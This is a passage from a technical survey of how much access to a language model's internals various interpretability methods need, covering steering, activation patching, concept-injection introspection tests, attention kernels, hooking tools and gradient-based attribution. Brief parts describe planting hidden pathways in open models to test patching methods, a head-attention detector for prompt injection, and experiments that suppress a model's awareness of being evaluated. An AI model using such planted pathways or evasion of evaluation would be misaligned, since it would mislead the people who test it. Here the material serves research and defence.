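where d(j) is the feature's decoder vector. If each feature has its own threshold, the server needs only that feature's encoder vector, bias, threshold and decoder vector. Some SAEs instead keep only the strongest few features for each activation, and for these the server needs the whole encoder. Directional ablation has a similar form, as Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *One Token Can Be Enough*: it adds a multiple of v that depends on the current activation. An interface that only adds fixed vectors therefore supports steering but neither of these two methods.

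### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (2024) generalises the copying of activations from one run to another. The researcher takes an activation from one prompt and inserts it at a chosen position and layer of another prompt, possibly in a different model. The researcher can use the second prompt to ask what the inserted activation represents, and the model answers in ordinary text. Users can therefore learn about an activation without receiving its values, so an owner who lets them copy activations also gives them a way to find out something about what those activations represent.

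The logit lens is a special case in which the researcher copies an activation from an intermediate layer to the output of the last layer at the same position. The model then applies its own final normalisation and unembedding, so a researcher who can make this copy and see logprobs does not need the weights for those steps.

### When the write has to happen

Changing one token's activations can affect later tokens only through attention's keys and values, which the server stores during prefill and reuses for every token it generates. Suppose a user adds a vector to the residual stream of the fifth prompt token after layer 20. The layers above 20 compute that token's keys and values from the changed stream, so the change can affect later tokens. If the user adds the vector after those layers have stored their keys and values, it has no effect on the generated text. Some servers also keep keys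 and values from earlier requests that began with the same text, and these servers have to recompute the stored values and keys when a new request changes activations.

Each generated token has its own residual stream, and a vector added to the prompt can influence it only through attention. Steering methods therefore usually add the vector again at every generated token, which requires write access throughout decoding.

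Zhu and Zhu tested whether steering needs to be repeated throughout a run. They applied existing steering methods for a short span starting at the last prompt token, then stopped. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the effect of full steering and did less damage to the model's general abilities. On tasks where the model reasoned at length before answering, this brief steering still influenced the answer's format.

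Changing one token's activation changes both its key and its value, which can have the same effect on an attention head as adding a word to the prompt. This has been proved only for a single layer with everything else held fixed, so the proof doesn't cover a whole model. Experiments suggest that an interface that lets users change activations only during prefill would still support a good deal of steering.

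### Choices that change the result

Patching results depend on how the researcher alters the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing a landmark's name with another name against adding random noise to the name's embedding. In GPT-2 XL, the highest patching effect among the middle MLP layers was two to five times as large with noise as with a replacement name. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it doesn't reach on real text, and they recommend replacement.

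They also recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer. A probability already close to zero can hardly fall further, so it tends to hide components that work against the right answer. These experiments date from 2023 and mostly used GPT-2, but every patching experiment involves the same choices.

Ablation can miss components that matter. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite work in which normally inactive parts of a model took over when a component was ablated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore looks for agreement between several tests: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

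### The subspace illusion

Patching often replaces a whole activation, which mixes many kinds of information. A more precise version replaces only the part along one direction v. If a(A) and a(B) are the activations on prompts A and B, and v has length 1, the patched activation for prompt B is

a(B) + (v · a(A) − v · a(B)) v

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching an activation along one direction can change the output as expected even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers. The first is 2 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on both prompts, but changing it would change the output. Patching A's component along v = (1, 1) / √2 into B changes B's activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the output changes because the second number is no longer 0. The patch has turned a difference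 in the first number into a change in the second, which doesn't differ between the prompts when the model runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues expect this problem to be common among MLP neurons and less common for patches in the residual stream. In the small Llama model, an MLP block has 10,240 more neurons than outputs, so at least that many independent directions in neuron space have no effect on the block's output.

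Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They point out that the proposed test can also reject a correct explanation. The test removes the part of v that has no effect on later layers and checks whether the patch still works. In a toy network that copies its input through one hidden unit, the direction of that unit is clearly the correct one to patch. Patching along it changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should, but after the removal the output only reaches 1.8, so the correct explanation fails the test.

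The reply to the illusion paper also called the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patches in the model's MLP layers switched its answer in at most 4.2% of cases, on a task that it solves 91.6% of the time. The illusion paper had based its argument on partial changes in the logit difference, which can be large even when the answer stays the same. The disagreement seems to have narrowed since then, as Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote a later version of the illusion paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

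Neither side had a model in which the right answer was known independently. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built such models by planting hidden pathways in four open models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention can activate them. Disabling them shows which successful patches depended on them. On one task, choosing "he" or "she" after text such as "The king from Paris said that", Liu and Chen used a method that searches for the direction whose patch best produces the desired answer. When the planted pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their usual range, they were the main cause of 81% to 100% of the method's successes on this task.

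According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), many kinds of intervention push activations away from the values they take on real text. But Liu and Chen found that simple checks of this distance were worse than chance at detecting misleading patches on the pronoun task, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. The misleading patches were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

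A better check limits each later MLP neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. Its AUROCs were 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models for pathways that kept every neuron within its range. The check also needs read and write access to individual neurons.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one setting, where Liu and Chen had barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The illusion therefore seems to be rare in ordinary use, at least in the form the check can detect, but it is a greater concern when an optimiser chose the direction.

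### Steering compared with prompting

Researchers use steering to control what a model writes and to test whether a direction in its activations means what they think it does. For control, prompting is the obvious alternative. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The task was to work a concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the score zero.

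| Method | Average score | Access beyond sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | None |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | Gradients for the added weights |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for detection and steering | 0.543 | Write and gradients |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | Write, and averages of activations |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | Write, and a finished SAE |
| Linear probe direction | 0.098 | Write, and activations for training |

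Prompting performed best, although it needs the least access. Stronger steering couldn't close the gap because it always made the answers less relevant to the instruction. Linear probes were among the best methods at detecting concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.940, but adding the probe's direction to the activations had little useful effect (last row).

Later work improved steering without overturning this result. Jørgensen and Hansen attributed part of the SAEs' poor performance to bad labels. They matched features to the tags that users had given Stack Exchange posts, and they chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With labels from several Stack Exchange forums, SAE steering performed nearly as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting. They describe the method as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

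*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a simple steering model to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, with a different strength at each token. The steering model compared favourably with prompting on AxBench but did worse than prompting on a benchmark with more complex instructions. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly found that steering could match or beat prompting for broad behaviours but fell well behind as the requested behaviour became more specific.

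For most practical control, then, outsiders lose little by not having write access to a model's activations. They lose more in experiments where an added instruction would spoil the test, such as those that try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being evaluated.

### Concept injection

Suppose a model outputs "I am thinking about the sea", and a probe detects the concept of the sea in its activations. The report may be based on those activations, or the prompt may have caused both separately. A researcher can't tell which by only reading the activations, and has to change them while keeping the prompt the same to see whether the report changes.

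*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect a vector added to their activations. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the residual stream on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the average for other words. A new prompt told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey added the vector from just before the question until the end of the response. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the right concept. The report also had to come before any mention of the word, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own output.

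Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, and random vectors worked less well even at much greater strength.

Another experiment depended on when Lindsey changed the activations. He put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident, but when he added the "bread" vector to activations before the word, the model answered that it was intentional.

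The main dispute is about how much information these reports contain. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on open Qwen and Llama models and concluded that the models can detect that something is unusual but do not reliably identify the concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change still counts as introspection if the report depends on the change and isn't just a direct translation of the change into words.

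A simpler problem with small models, according to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), is that an injection can make them more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Training can produce much better scores. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a fine-tuned model that detected up to 95.5% of injections with no false positives. But *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) warns, citing other work, that a trained model's reports may rely on signals that merely correlate with the injection.

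In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it computed the keys and values for a fixed first exchange. They then removed the steering vector and asked the model about an injection. This timing rules out some of the simpler explanations for its answer, because the model was no longer being steered when it answered and hadn't written any steered text from which to infer the answer.

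With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, these probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Injections hardly affected answers to factual control questions, but they shifted answers to some confusing questions by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty. However, the document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

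This experiment needed read access to activations as well as write access. When asked the plain question, the model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not a vector had been injected. The logit lens showed a strong "yes" signal between layers 58 and 62 of 64, but the signal faded in the last few layers. A researcher who could inject the vector but saw only generated text would probably have concluded that the model detected nothing.

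## Residual stream access versus access to heads, neurons and attention patterns

The probes, steering vectors and injected concepts described so far mostly worked on the residual stream. Reading the stream at every layer reveals a good deal about what the model did from one layer to the next, but not which attention heads or neurons did it. Some methods exist only to identify those heads and neurons.

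### Subtracting one reading from the next

Each layer adds the outputs of its two blocks to the stream, so two successive readings give the layer's total contribution:

x(l+1) − x(l) = attention(l) + MLP(l)

A third reading between the blocks, x(mid), separates them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes the layer's update in two steps, which rearrange to

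x(mid) − x(l) = attention(l)

x(l+1) − x(mid) = MLP(l)

In the small Llama model, 65 readings per token are enough to recover the outputs of all 64 blocks. A user with write access can also patch a whole block. To replace an attention output a with the output a′ from another run, the user writes x(mid) − a + a′ into the stream.

Subtracting one residual stream reading from another can't separate the attention heads, because the attention block in this model adds the outputs of its 32 heads together before they reach the stream. Someone who also has the block's output matrix might be able to undo the sum. Each head produces 128 numbers, so the 32 heads produce 4,096, which is also the width of the stream. The matrix is therefore square and probably invertible. In Qwen3-0.6B, the 16 heads produce 2,048 numbers but the stream has only 1,024, so the sum doesn't determine the heads' outputs. In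 either model, anyone with the weights can more easily recompute the layer from the readings at its input. The limits of residual access therefore matter most to people who don't have the weights.

Subtraction can't separate the two blocks' outputs in models such as GPT-J and Pythia, which feed the same x(l) to the attention and MLP blocks in parallel and add both outputs at once. These models have no x(mid), so the difference between readings gives only the sum of their outputs.

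Normalisation can also limit what subtracting one residual stream reading from another recovers. Gemma 2 normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream, so subtraction gives the normalised vector, not the one the heads or neurons produced. The original 2017 transformer normalised the whole stream after the addition, so the difference between readings mixes the block's contribution with a change to everything already in the stream.

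Rounding also erases small contributions. Most models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that between 64 and 128 can represent only multiples of 0.5. If an entry of the stream is 100 and a block adds 0.1, the stored value stays at 100 and subtraction gives zero. The stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so the loss is usually worst in late layers.

The popular serving engine vLLM stores the residual stream as two separate tensors, whose sum is the full stream. A hook that reads only one of them does not return the full residual stream. *VERS* (2026), a steering method for reasoning models, therefore edits the sum.

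### What component access adds

Written out, a head's comparison of the query for token i with the key for token j is

score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

where d is the length of the two vectors. If A(i, j) is the attention pattern, the softmax of these scores, the head's average of the value vectors is

z(i) = Σ A(i, j) v(j)

Component-level access exposes each attention head's queries, keys, values, attention pattern and weighted average of the values (z), as well as the individual neurons in the MLP block. In a mixture-of-experts model, it also shows which experts each token was routed to and how heavily each expert was weighted. This can't be read from the residual stream, because the layer combines the experts' outputs before adding them to the stream.

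Attention patterns take by far the most space. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens in the small Llama model, storing one residual vector per token per layer takes about 0.5 GB. Storing the patterns of the model's 1,024 heads takes about 8 GB, although nearly half of their entries are zero because tokens never attend to later ones. At 20,000 tokens, the residual vectors take ten times as much space and the patterns a hundred times as much.

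### A worked case from GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explained how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The metric, the logit of the correct name ("Mary") minus the logit of the repeated name ("John"), averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such prompts. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

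GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does most of the work in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and add a signal that the name is a repeat. Induction heads produce a similar signal by another route.
2. At the last token, S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and move the signal there.
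3. The signal changes the queries of the name mover heads, also at the last token, so that they attend to "Mary" instead of "John". They copy the name they attend to, which raises its logit.

The circuit is now a standard example. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's heads by layer and number. The steps that led to the circuit's discovery in 2022 show which findings depended on component-level access.

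#### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution splits the metric into contributions from different parts of the model. The last residual vector is a sum, so each part c of that sum contributes

c · (u(Mary) − u(John)) / σ

where u(Mary) and u(John) are the two names' columns in the unembedding matrix and σ is the factor by which the final normalisation divides the stream. The formula leaves out the normalisation's other parameters. It also treats σ as fixed, although σ depends on the whole stream. Wang and colleagues left out σ when they plotted the heads' contributions and noted that approximate corrections gave similar results.

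A user with residual readings and the two columns can calculate this for every block, but not for every head. This matters in GPT-2 small, where head 0 in layer 10 raises the logit of "Mary" and head 7 in the same layer lowers it. Their contributions partly cancel in the block's total, so a residual reading understates each head's effect.

#### Path patching

A head can affect the metric directly or by changing what later heads do. Ordinary activation patching measures both effects together. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the effect of one head through one chosen route:

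1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and store every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head's output from the altered prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs and let the MLP blocks recompute. Record the value that now arrives at the receiver, for example the query of a name mover head.
3. Run the original prompt once more, write the recorded value into the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and measure the metric.

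"Interpretability in the Wild" started at the logits and worked backward. The first search found three name mover heads, and a search for heads that affect the name movers' queries found four S-inhibition heads. Searches through the values and keys of the heads already found led to the duplicate token heads, the induction heads and the heads that support them.

Testing all 144 heads as senders to one receiver takes up to 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 forward passes per pair of prompts, and Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs. Path patching needs write access to individual heads' outputs, queries, keys and values. It doesn't need attention patterns, which Wang and colleagues used to interpret the heads after path patching had found them. For instance, the name movers' average attention weight on "Mary" was 0.59.

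#### Induction heads

An induction head completes repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head attends from the second "A" to "B" and raises the logit of "B". To detect such heads, Wang and colleagues gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. They computed two scores for every head:

- The previous-token score is the average attention weight from each token to the one before it.
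- The induction score is the average attention weight from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence, 99 positions back.

These scores require only the attention patterns, not labels, weights or write access. The copying part of the definition also requires direct logit attribution for single heads. A user without component-level access can still see that a model predicts the repeated half better than the first, and can find the layers whose attention blocks help, but can't identify the heads responsible.

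#### What survives with residual access

The last column of this table is for a user who can read and write the residual stream before and after every block and can see logprobs.

| Step in the 2022 study | Access that Wang and colleagues used | With residual access only |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the preference for "Mary" | Logits | Possible |
| Find direct effects on the logits | Outputs of single heads | Whole blocks only |
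| See which tokens a head attends to | Attention patterns | Impossible |
| Find which heads affect which others | Writes to single heads | Impossible, though patching shows the layers where information moves between tokens |
| Detect induction heads | Attention patterns | Impossible |
| Disable heads | Writes to single heads | Whole blocks only |
| Test the explanation with new prompts | Logits | Possible |

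Disabling whole attention blocks is a poor substitute for disabling individual heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the metric fell by only 5% because eight backup heads took over. Two of the name movers and two of the backups are in layer 9, so a user who disables that layer's entire attention block removes all four at once and can't observe the backups taking over.

The test with new prompts needs the least access. The explanation implies that the model should do worse if "Mary" also appears twice. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

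Full component-level access did not produce a complete explanation either. With every head outside the circuit disabled, the model kept 87% of the metric's original value of 3.56. But a worst-case search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 on the same metric.

### Why servers don't store attention patterns

Standard attention code writes all of a head's scores to the GPU's main memory, reads them back for the softmax, and writes the finished pattern to memory too. Moving these numbers takes most of the time. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined all the steps into one GPU program, a "fused kernel", that never writes the pattern to main memory.

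The kernel works through the keys and values in small blocks that fit into the GPU's fast on-chip memory. For each query it keeps only the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the average of the value vectors (o). It combines the results of two blocks as follows:

m = max(m1, m2)

ℓ = e^(m1−m) ℓ1 + e^(m2−m) ℓ2

o = (e^(m1−m) ℓ1 o1 + e^(m2−m) ℓ2 o2) / ℓ

The kernel then discards the block's scores. An attention weight is a score's exponential divided by the final ℓ, which is available only after the last block, and by then the earlier scores are gone. The output matches that of standard attention apart from rounding. In a test with GPT-2 medium that included the backward pass, the new kernel cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

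Two faster versions were out by 2024, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), and fused kernels are now routine in serving. For example, *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) runs six recent models on vLLM, all with fused kernels.

A fused attention kernel makes only the attention scores and patterns unavailable. It takes queries, keys and values as input and returns z, each head's weighted average of the values, so a server can still expose all of these. Path patching and direct logit attribution for single heads therefore remain possible.

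A researcher who needs the patterns can switch to "eager" attention, the slower standard code that stores them, or capture the queries and keys and recompute the patterns afterwards. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version of IBM's plug-in, which uses the second method. One of the paper's examples detects prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. It takes the last token's query in 41 selected heads and recomputes the attention from that token to the original instruction, with a low score suggesting an attack.

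It makes sense to recompute attention patterns on the server. In the small Llama model, the keys that one head needs for a 2,000-token prompt take up about 512 kilobytes, but the last token's attention weights take up only 4 kilobytes. However, recomputing a pattern only lets a researcher read it. Changing a pattern during the run, or holding the patterns fixed as attribution graphs do, still requires eager attention or a modified kernel.

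### DMI-Lib and the cost of reading components

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a system that reads components during normal serving. Ordinary PyTorch hooks call Python code in the middle of a forward pass, which makes the GPU wait and prevents the engine from replaying a recorded sequence of GPU operations. DMI-Lib instead inserts a small operation into the model that copies the activation into reserved GPU memory. A separate process then moves the copy to the host computer while the model continues running.

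Yu and colleagues checked which activations DMI-Lib could read from Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM, and whether reading them changed any bit of the model's output.

| Hook points | Readable | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | Yes | None |
| Residual stream and its normalised copies | Yes | None at 32-bit precision |
| Queries and keys | Yes | Small differences in bfloat16, none at 32-bit precision |
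| Values, head averages z, attention output | Yes | None |
| Attention scores and patterns | No | Not applicable |
| MLP input, neurons and output | Yes | None |
| Final normalisation and logits | Yes | None |

A hook can change the output because it forces the model to store an activation at that point, which rounds the value to 16 bits. Without the hook, the compiler may merge the operations on either side and keep the value in 32-bit precision between them.

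DMI-Lib's developers ran the main speed test themselves in the first half of 2026, using three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on Hugging Face's Transformers library, with seven hooks in every layer. DMI-Lib slowed generation by 0.4% to 6.8%, compared with 34.0% to 59.8% for PyTorch hooks and 54.1% to 71.2% for NNsight. Some of the competing tools have changed since. In a separate test on vLLM, the developers found an earlier version of IBM's plug-in unusable, with a delay before the first token 10 to 15 times as long as normal. According to Ko and colleagues, the version from November 2026 keeps the recorded GPU operations by default and slows decoding only slightly.

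DMI-Lib's low overhead also depends on how much a user reads. Prompt processing produces activations fastest, and in a test of this phase alone, a small set of hooks added 12.9% to 31.6% to the running time. Turning on all 325 hooks, including attention patterns from eager attention, added 575% to 726%. PyTorch hooks were slower still, adding 807%. The bottleneck is the connection between the GPU and the host computer, and a larger buffer only takes longer to fill. Skipping some requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56% in one test.

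Yu and colleagues also ran a prompt of the Mary-and-John type through Qwen3-0.6B with eager attention. One head in layer 2 attended from each repeated name to its first occurrence, as the duplicate token heads in GPT-2 do. The result covers one prompt and one of 448 heads, and they didn't patch the head to test whether the model's answer depends on it. It shows that DMI-Lib can deliver attention patterns, but is only weak evidence of whether the GPT-2 circuit exists in Qwen.

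### What current tools expose

Most tools for open models reach further into the network than vLLM's built-in feature does.

| Tool | Residual stream | Single heads | Attention patterns | Neurons | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNsight | Yes | Yes | With eager attention | Yes | Yes |
| nnterp | Yes | No standard hook | With eager attention | No standard hook | Yes |
| TransformerLens 3 | Yes | Yes | With eager attention | Yes | Yes |
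| vLLM's built-in extraction | Layer outputs only | No | No | No | No |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Yes | Queries and keys | Recomputed | No | Steering |
| DMI-Lib | Yes | Yes | With eager attention | Yes | No |

NNsight is the most general of these. It works with any PyTorch model and can reach values inside a module as well as the module's input and output. Its weakness is that every model family names its parts differently. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) adds standard names on top of NNsight, with direct access to the inputs and outputs of layers, attention blocks and MLP blocks. At the time, Dumas listed queries, keys, values, neurons and expert routing as future work, but users can still reach such values through NNsight. With eager attention, users can also rewrite attention patterns. An example in nnterp's *Advanced Features* removes all attention to the first token and rescales the remaining weights.

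TransformerLens used to rebuild each model in its own code. Since version 3.0, announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), it wraps the original Hugging Face models and supports 48 architectures. Older versions also merged the normalisation's parameters into the weights and centred the weights by default, but version 3 does this only if the user asks. Some activations therefore differ, and a probe or steering vector made with an older version may not fit those from version 3.

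TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the same hook name for the attention block's output and for the residual stream after attention. The two quantities differ by x(l), so a researcher who plans to subtract readings should first check which one the hook returns.

vLLM's developers built their extraction feature mainly for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the large model to check. Training a draft model takes many of the large model's layer outputs but no heads or neurons. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the feature sets up a dummy draft model that simply stores the activations it receives. At first it saved activations only for the prompt. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, users can now request them for generated tokens as well. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, written by DMI-Lib's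 developers, compares the two systems on Qwen3-4B. vLLM's feature returned 37 activations per token, one for each layer position, while DMI-Lib captured about 438, with 13 times as much data in total.

Layer outputs are enough for probes, lenses and comparing whole layers. Another vLLM plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, also covers only the residual stream, and its developers recommend NNsight or TransformerLens for other work. Researchers may not need to run a model for a first look at single heads. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced in June a viewer that covers more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

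## Methods that need gradients

According to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B. Measuring the effect of patching each one would take a separate forward pass, but a gradient gives an estimate of all these effects at once.

A gradient request names a metric M, a hook point and a token position. If h is the activation there, the server returns

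g = ∂M/∂h

Everything before the hook point stays fixed, and everything after it responds to the change in h.

### Attribution patching

If a vector d is added to h, the metric becomes

M(h + d) = M(h) + g · d + terms that depend on curvature

In activation patching, h is the activation from the altered run and d is the difference between the clean and altered activations. Dropping the curvature terms gives

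M(patched) − M(altered) ≈ (h(clean) − h(altered)) · g

Neel Nanda proposed this estimate under the name attribution patching. It takes three passes:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the altered prompt, store its activations and compute M.
3. Run one backward pass from M, which gives g at every hook point.

The rest is subtraction and multiplication. For the earlier example of 80 layers and 50 tokens, these three passes replace 4,000 forward passes. Many papers work in the opposite direction, using the gradient from the clean run and altered activations as the patch. This takes the same amount of computation, but the estimates can differ.

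The estimate is good when M is close to a straight line between the two activations. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens and M is 4 times its attention weight on one of them. With two tokens, the softmax reduces to

M = 4 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the difference between the two attention scores.

| Case | s, altered run | s, clean run | Gradient at altered run | Estimated change in M | Real change in M |
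|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Saturated | 8 | 0 | 0.0013 | −0.01 | −2.00 |

In the saturated case, the head already gives almost all its attention to one token, so a small change in s has almost no effect. The patch makes a large change, so the estimate is nearly 200 times too small. The estimate is also wrong for a patch in the opposite direction, because the gradient at s = 0 is 1, which predicts a change of 8 instead of 2.

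Real models show both kinds of error. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with real patching for connections between components and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. The method still recovered most components of circuits that researchers had found by hand, so it can help researchers decide what to patch even when its estimates are inaccurate.

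### AtP* and false negatives

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter. They rank the components by estimated effect, then patch the top ones to measure their actual effects. This exposes overestimates but misses any component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero, because that component is never patched. They designed AtP*, an improved version of attribution patching, to reduce these false negatives.

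To handle saturated attention, AtP* computes part of the patch exactly. It takes a query or key from the other prompt, recomputes the attention weights, and multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient of M with respect to them. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. It needs component-level access to queries, keys and attention patterns, and gradients at the patterns, which fused attention kernels never store.

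False negatives also arise when a component's effects cancel. Suppose a neuron raises M by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.1. If the linear estimate for the later layer is −1.0 instead of −0.9, the total estimate is zero. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's contribution, and averages the absolute values of the results. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −1.0, the estimate from that pass is 1.0, which raises the average and moves the neuron up the list. The backward passes can all reuse the same forward pass.

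In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching needed less compute to find the most important components than the non-gradient alternatives, such as patching random groups of components. AtP* improved on it. The repeated backward passes helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They also patched random subsets of the unchecked components to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

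### Integrated gradients

Another response to saturation is to measure the gradient at several points between the two activations. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced this method, integrated gradients, to find out which parts of an input matter to a network F. For an input x and a baseline input x′, the score of entry i is

score(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα

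with α running from 0 to 1. The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from x′ to x.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" illustrates saturation with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so using only that gradient attributes none of the output to x. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2, where it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in f.

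This illustrates completeness, the general property that the scores of all entries add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average over m points. With five points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the score in the example is only 0.8. By completeness it should be 1, so the approximation needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), although a translation model took 100 to 1,000.

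Applying integrated gradients to each attention head separately would take several backward passes per head, whereas patching a head takes one forward pass and measures its effect exactly. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) avoids this problem by blending the two prompts' token embeddings and running the whole model on each blend, so that all components share the same few runs.

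Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), scores edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. The score for an edge from u to v is the dot product of the change in u's output between the two prompts and the average gradient at v's input. They scored all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small with five forward and backward passes over the blended inputs, and three passes gave nearly the same results.

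EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with real patching on all six tasks tested, and the correlation for plain edge attribution was always lower. But EAP-IG didn't rank edges more accurately overall. It was better mainly at identifying the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a circuit. On subject-verb agreement, plain edge attribution missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, and its circuits didn't reproduce the model's behaviour at all until they had 1,000 edges. On the Mary-and-John task, circuits from both methods reproduced only about 60% of the model's preference, compared with more than 80% for circuits based on real patching.

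Much of the improvement may come just from using gradients at both ends of the path. A simpler method that averages the gradients from the clean and altered prompts did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. It doesn't blend embeddings, so it would work on a server that accepts only text.

Blending allows a wider choice of metrics, including the commonly used KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's next-token probabilities are from the original ones. On the unpatched clean prompt, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero at every hook point and plain attribution patching scores them all zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) favours this metric because researchers often use it to judge the finished circuit as well.

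### RelP

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the three passes of attribution patching but changes the rules of the backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes the new rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its parts so that the shares add up to the total.

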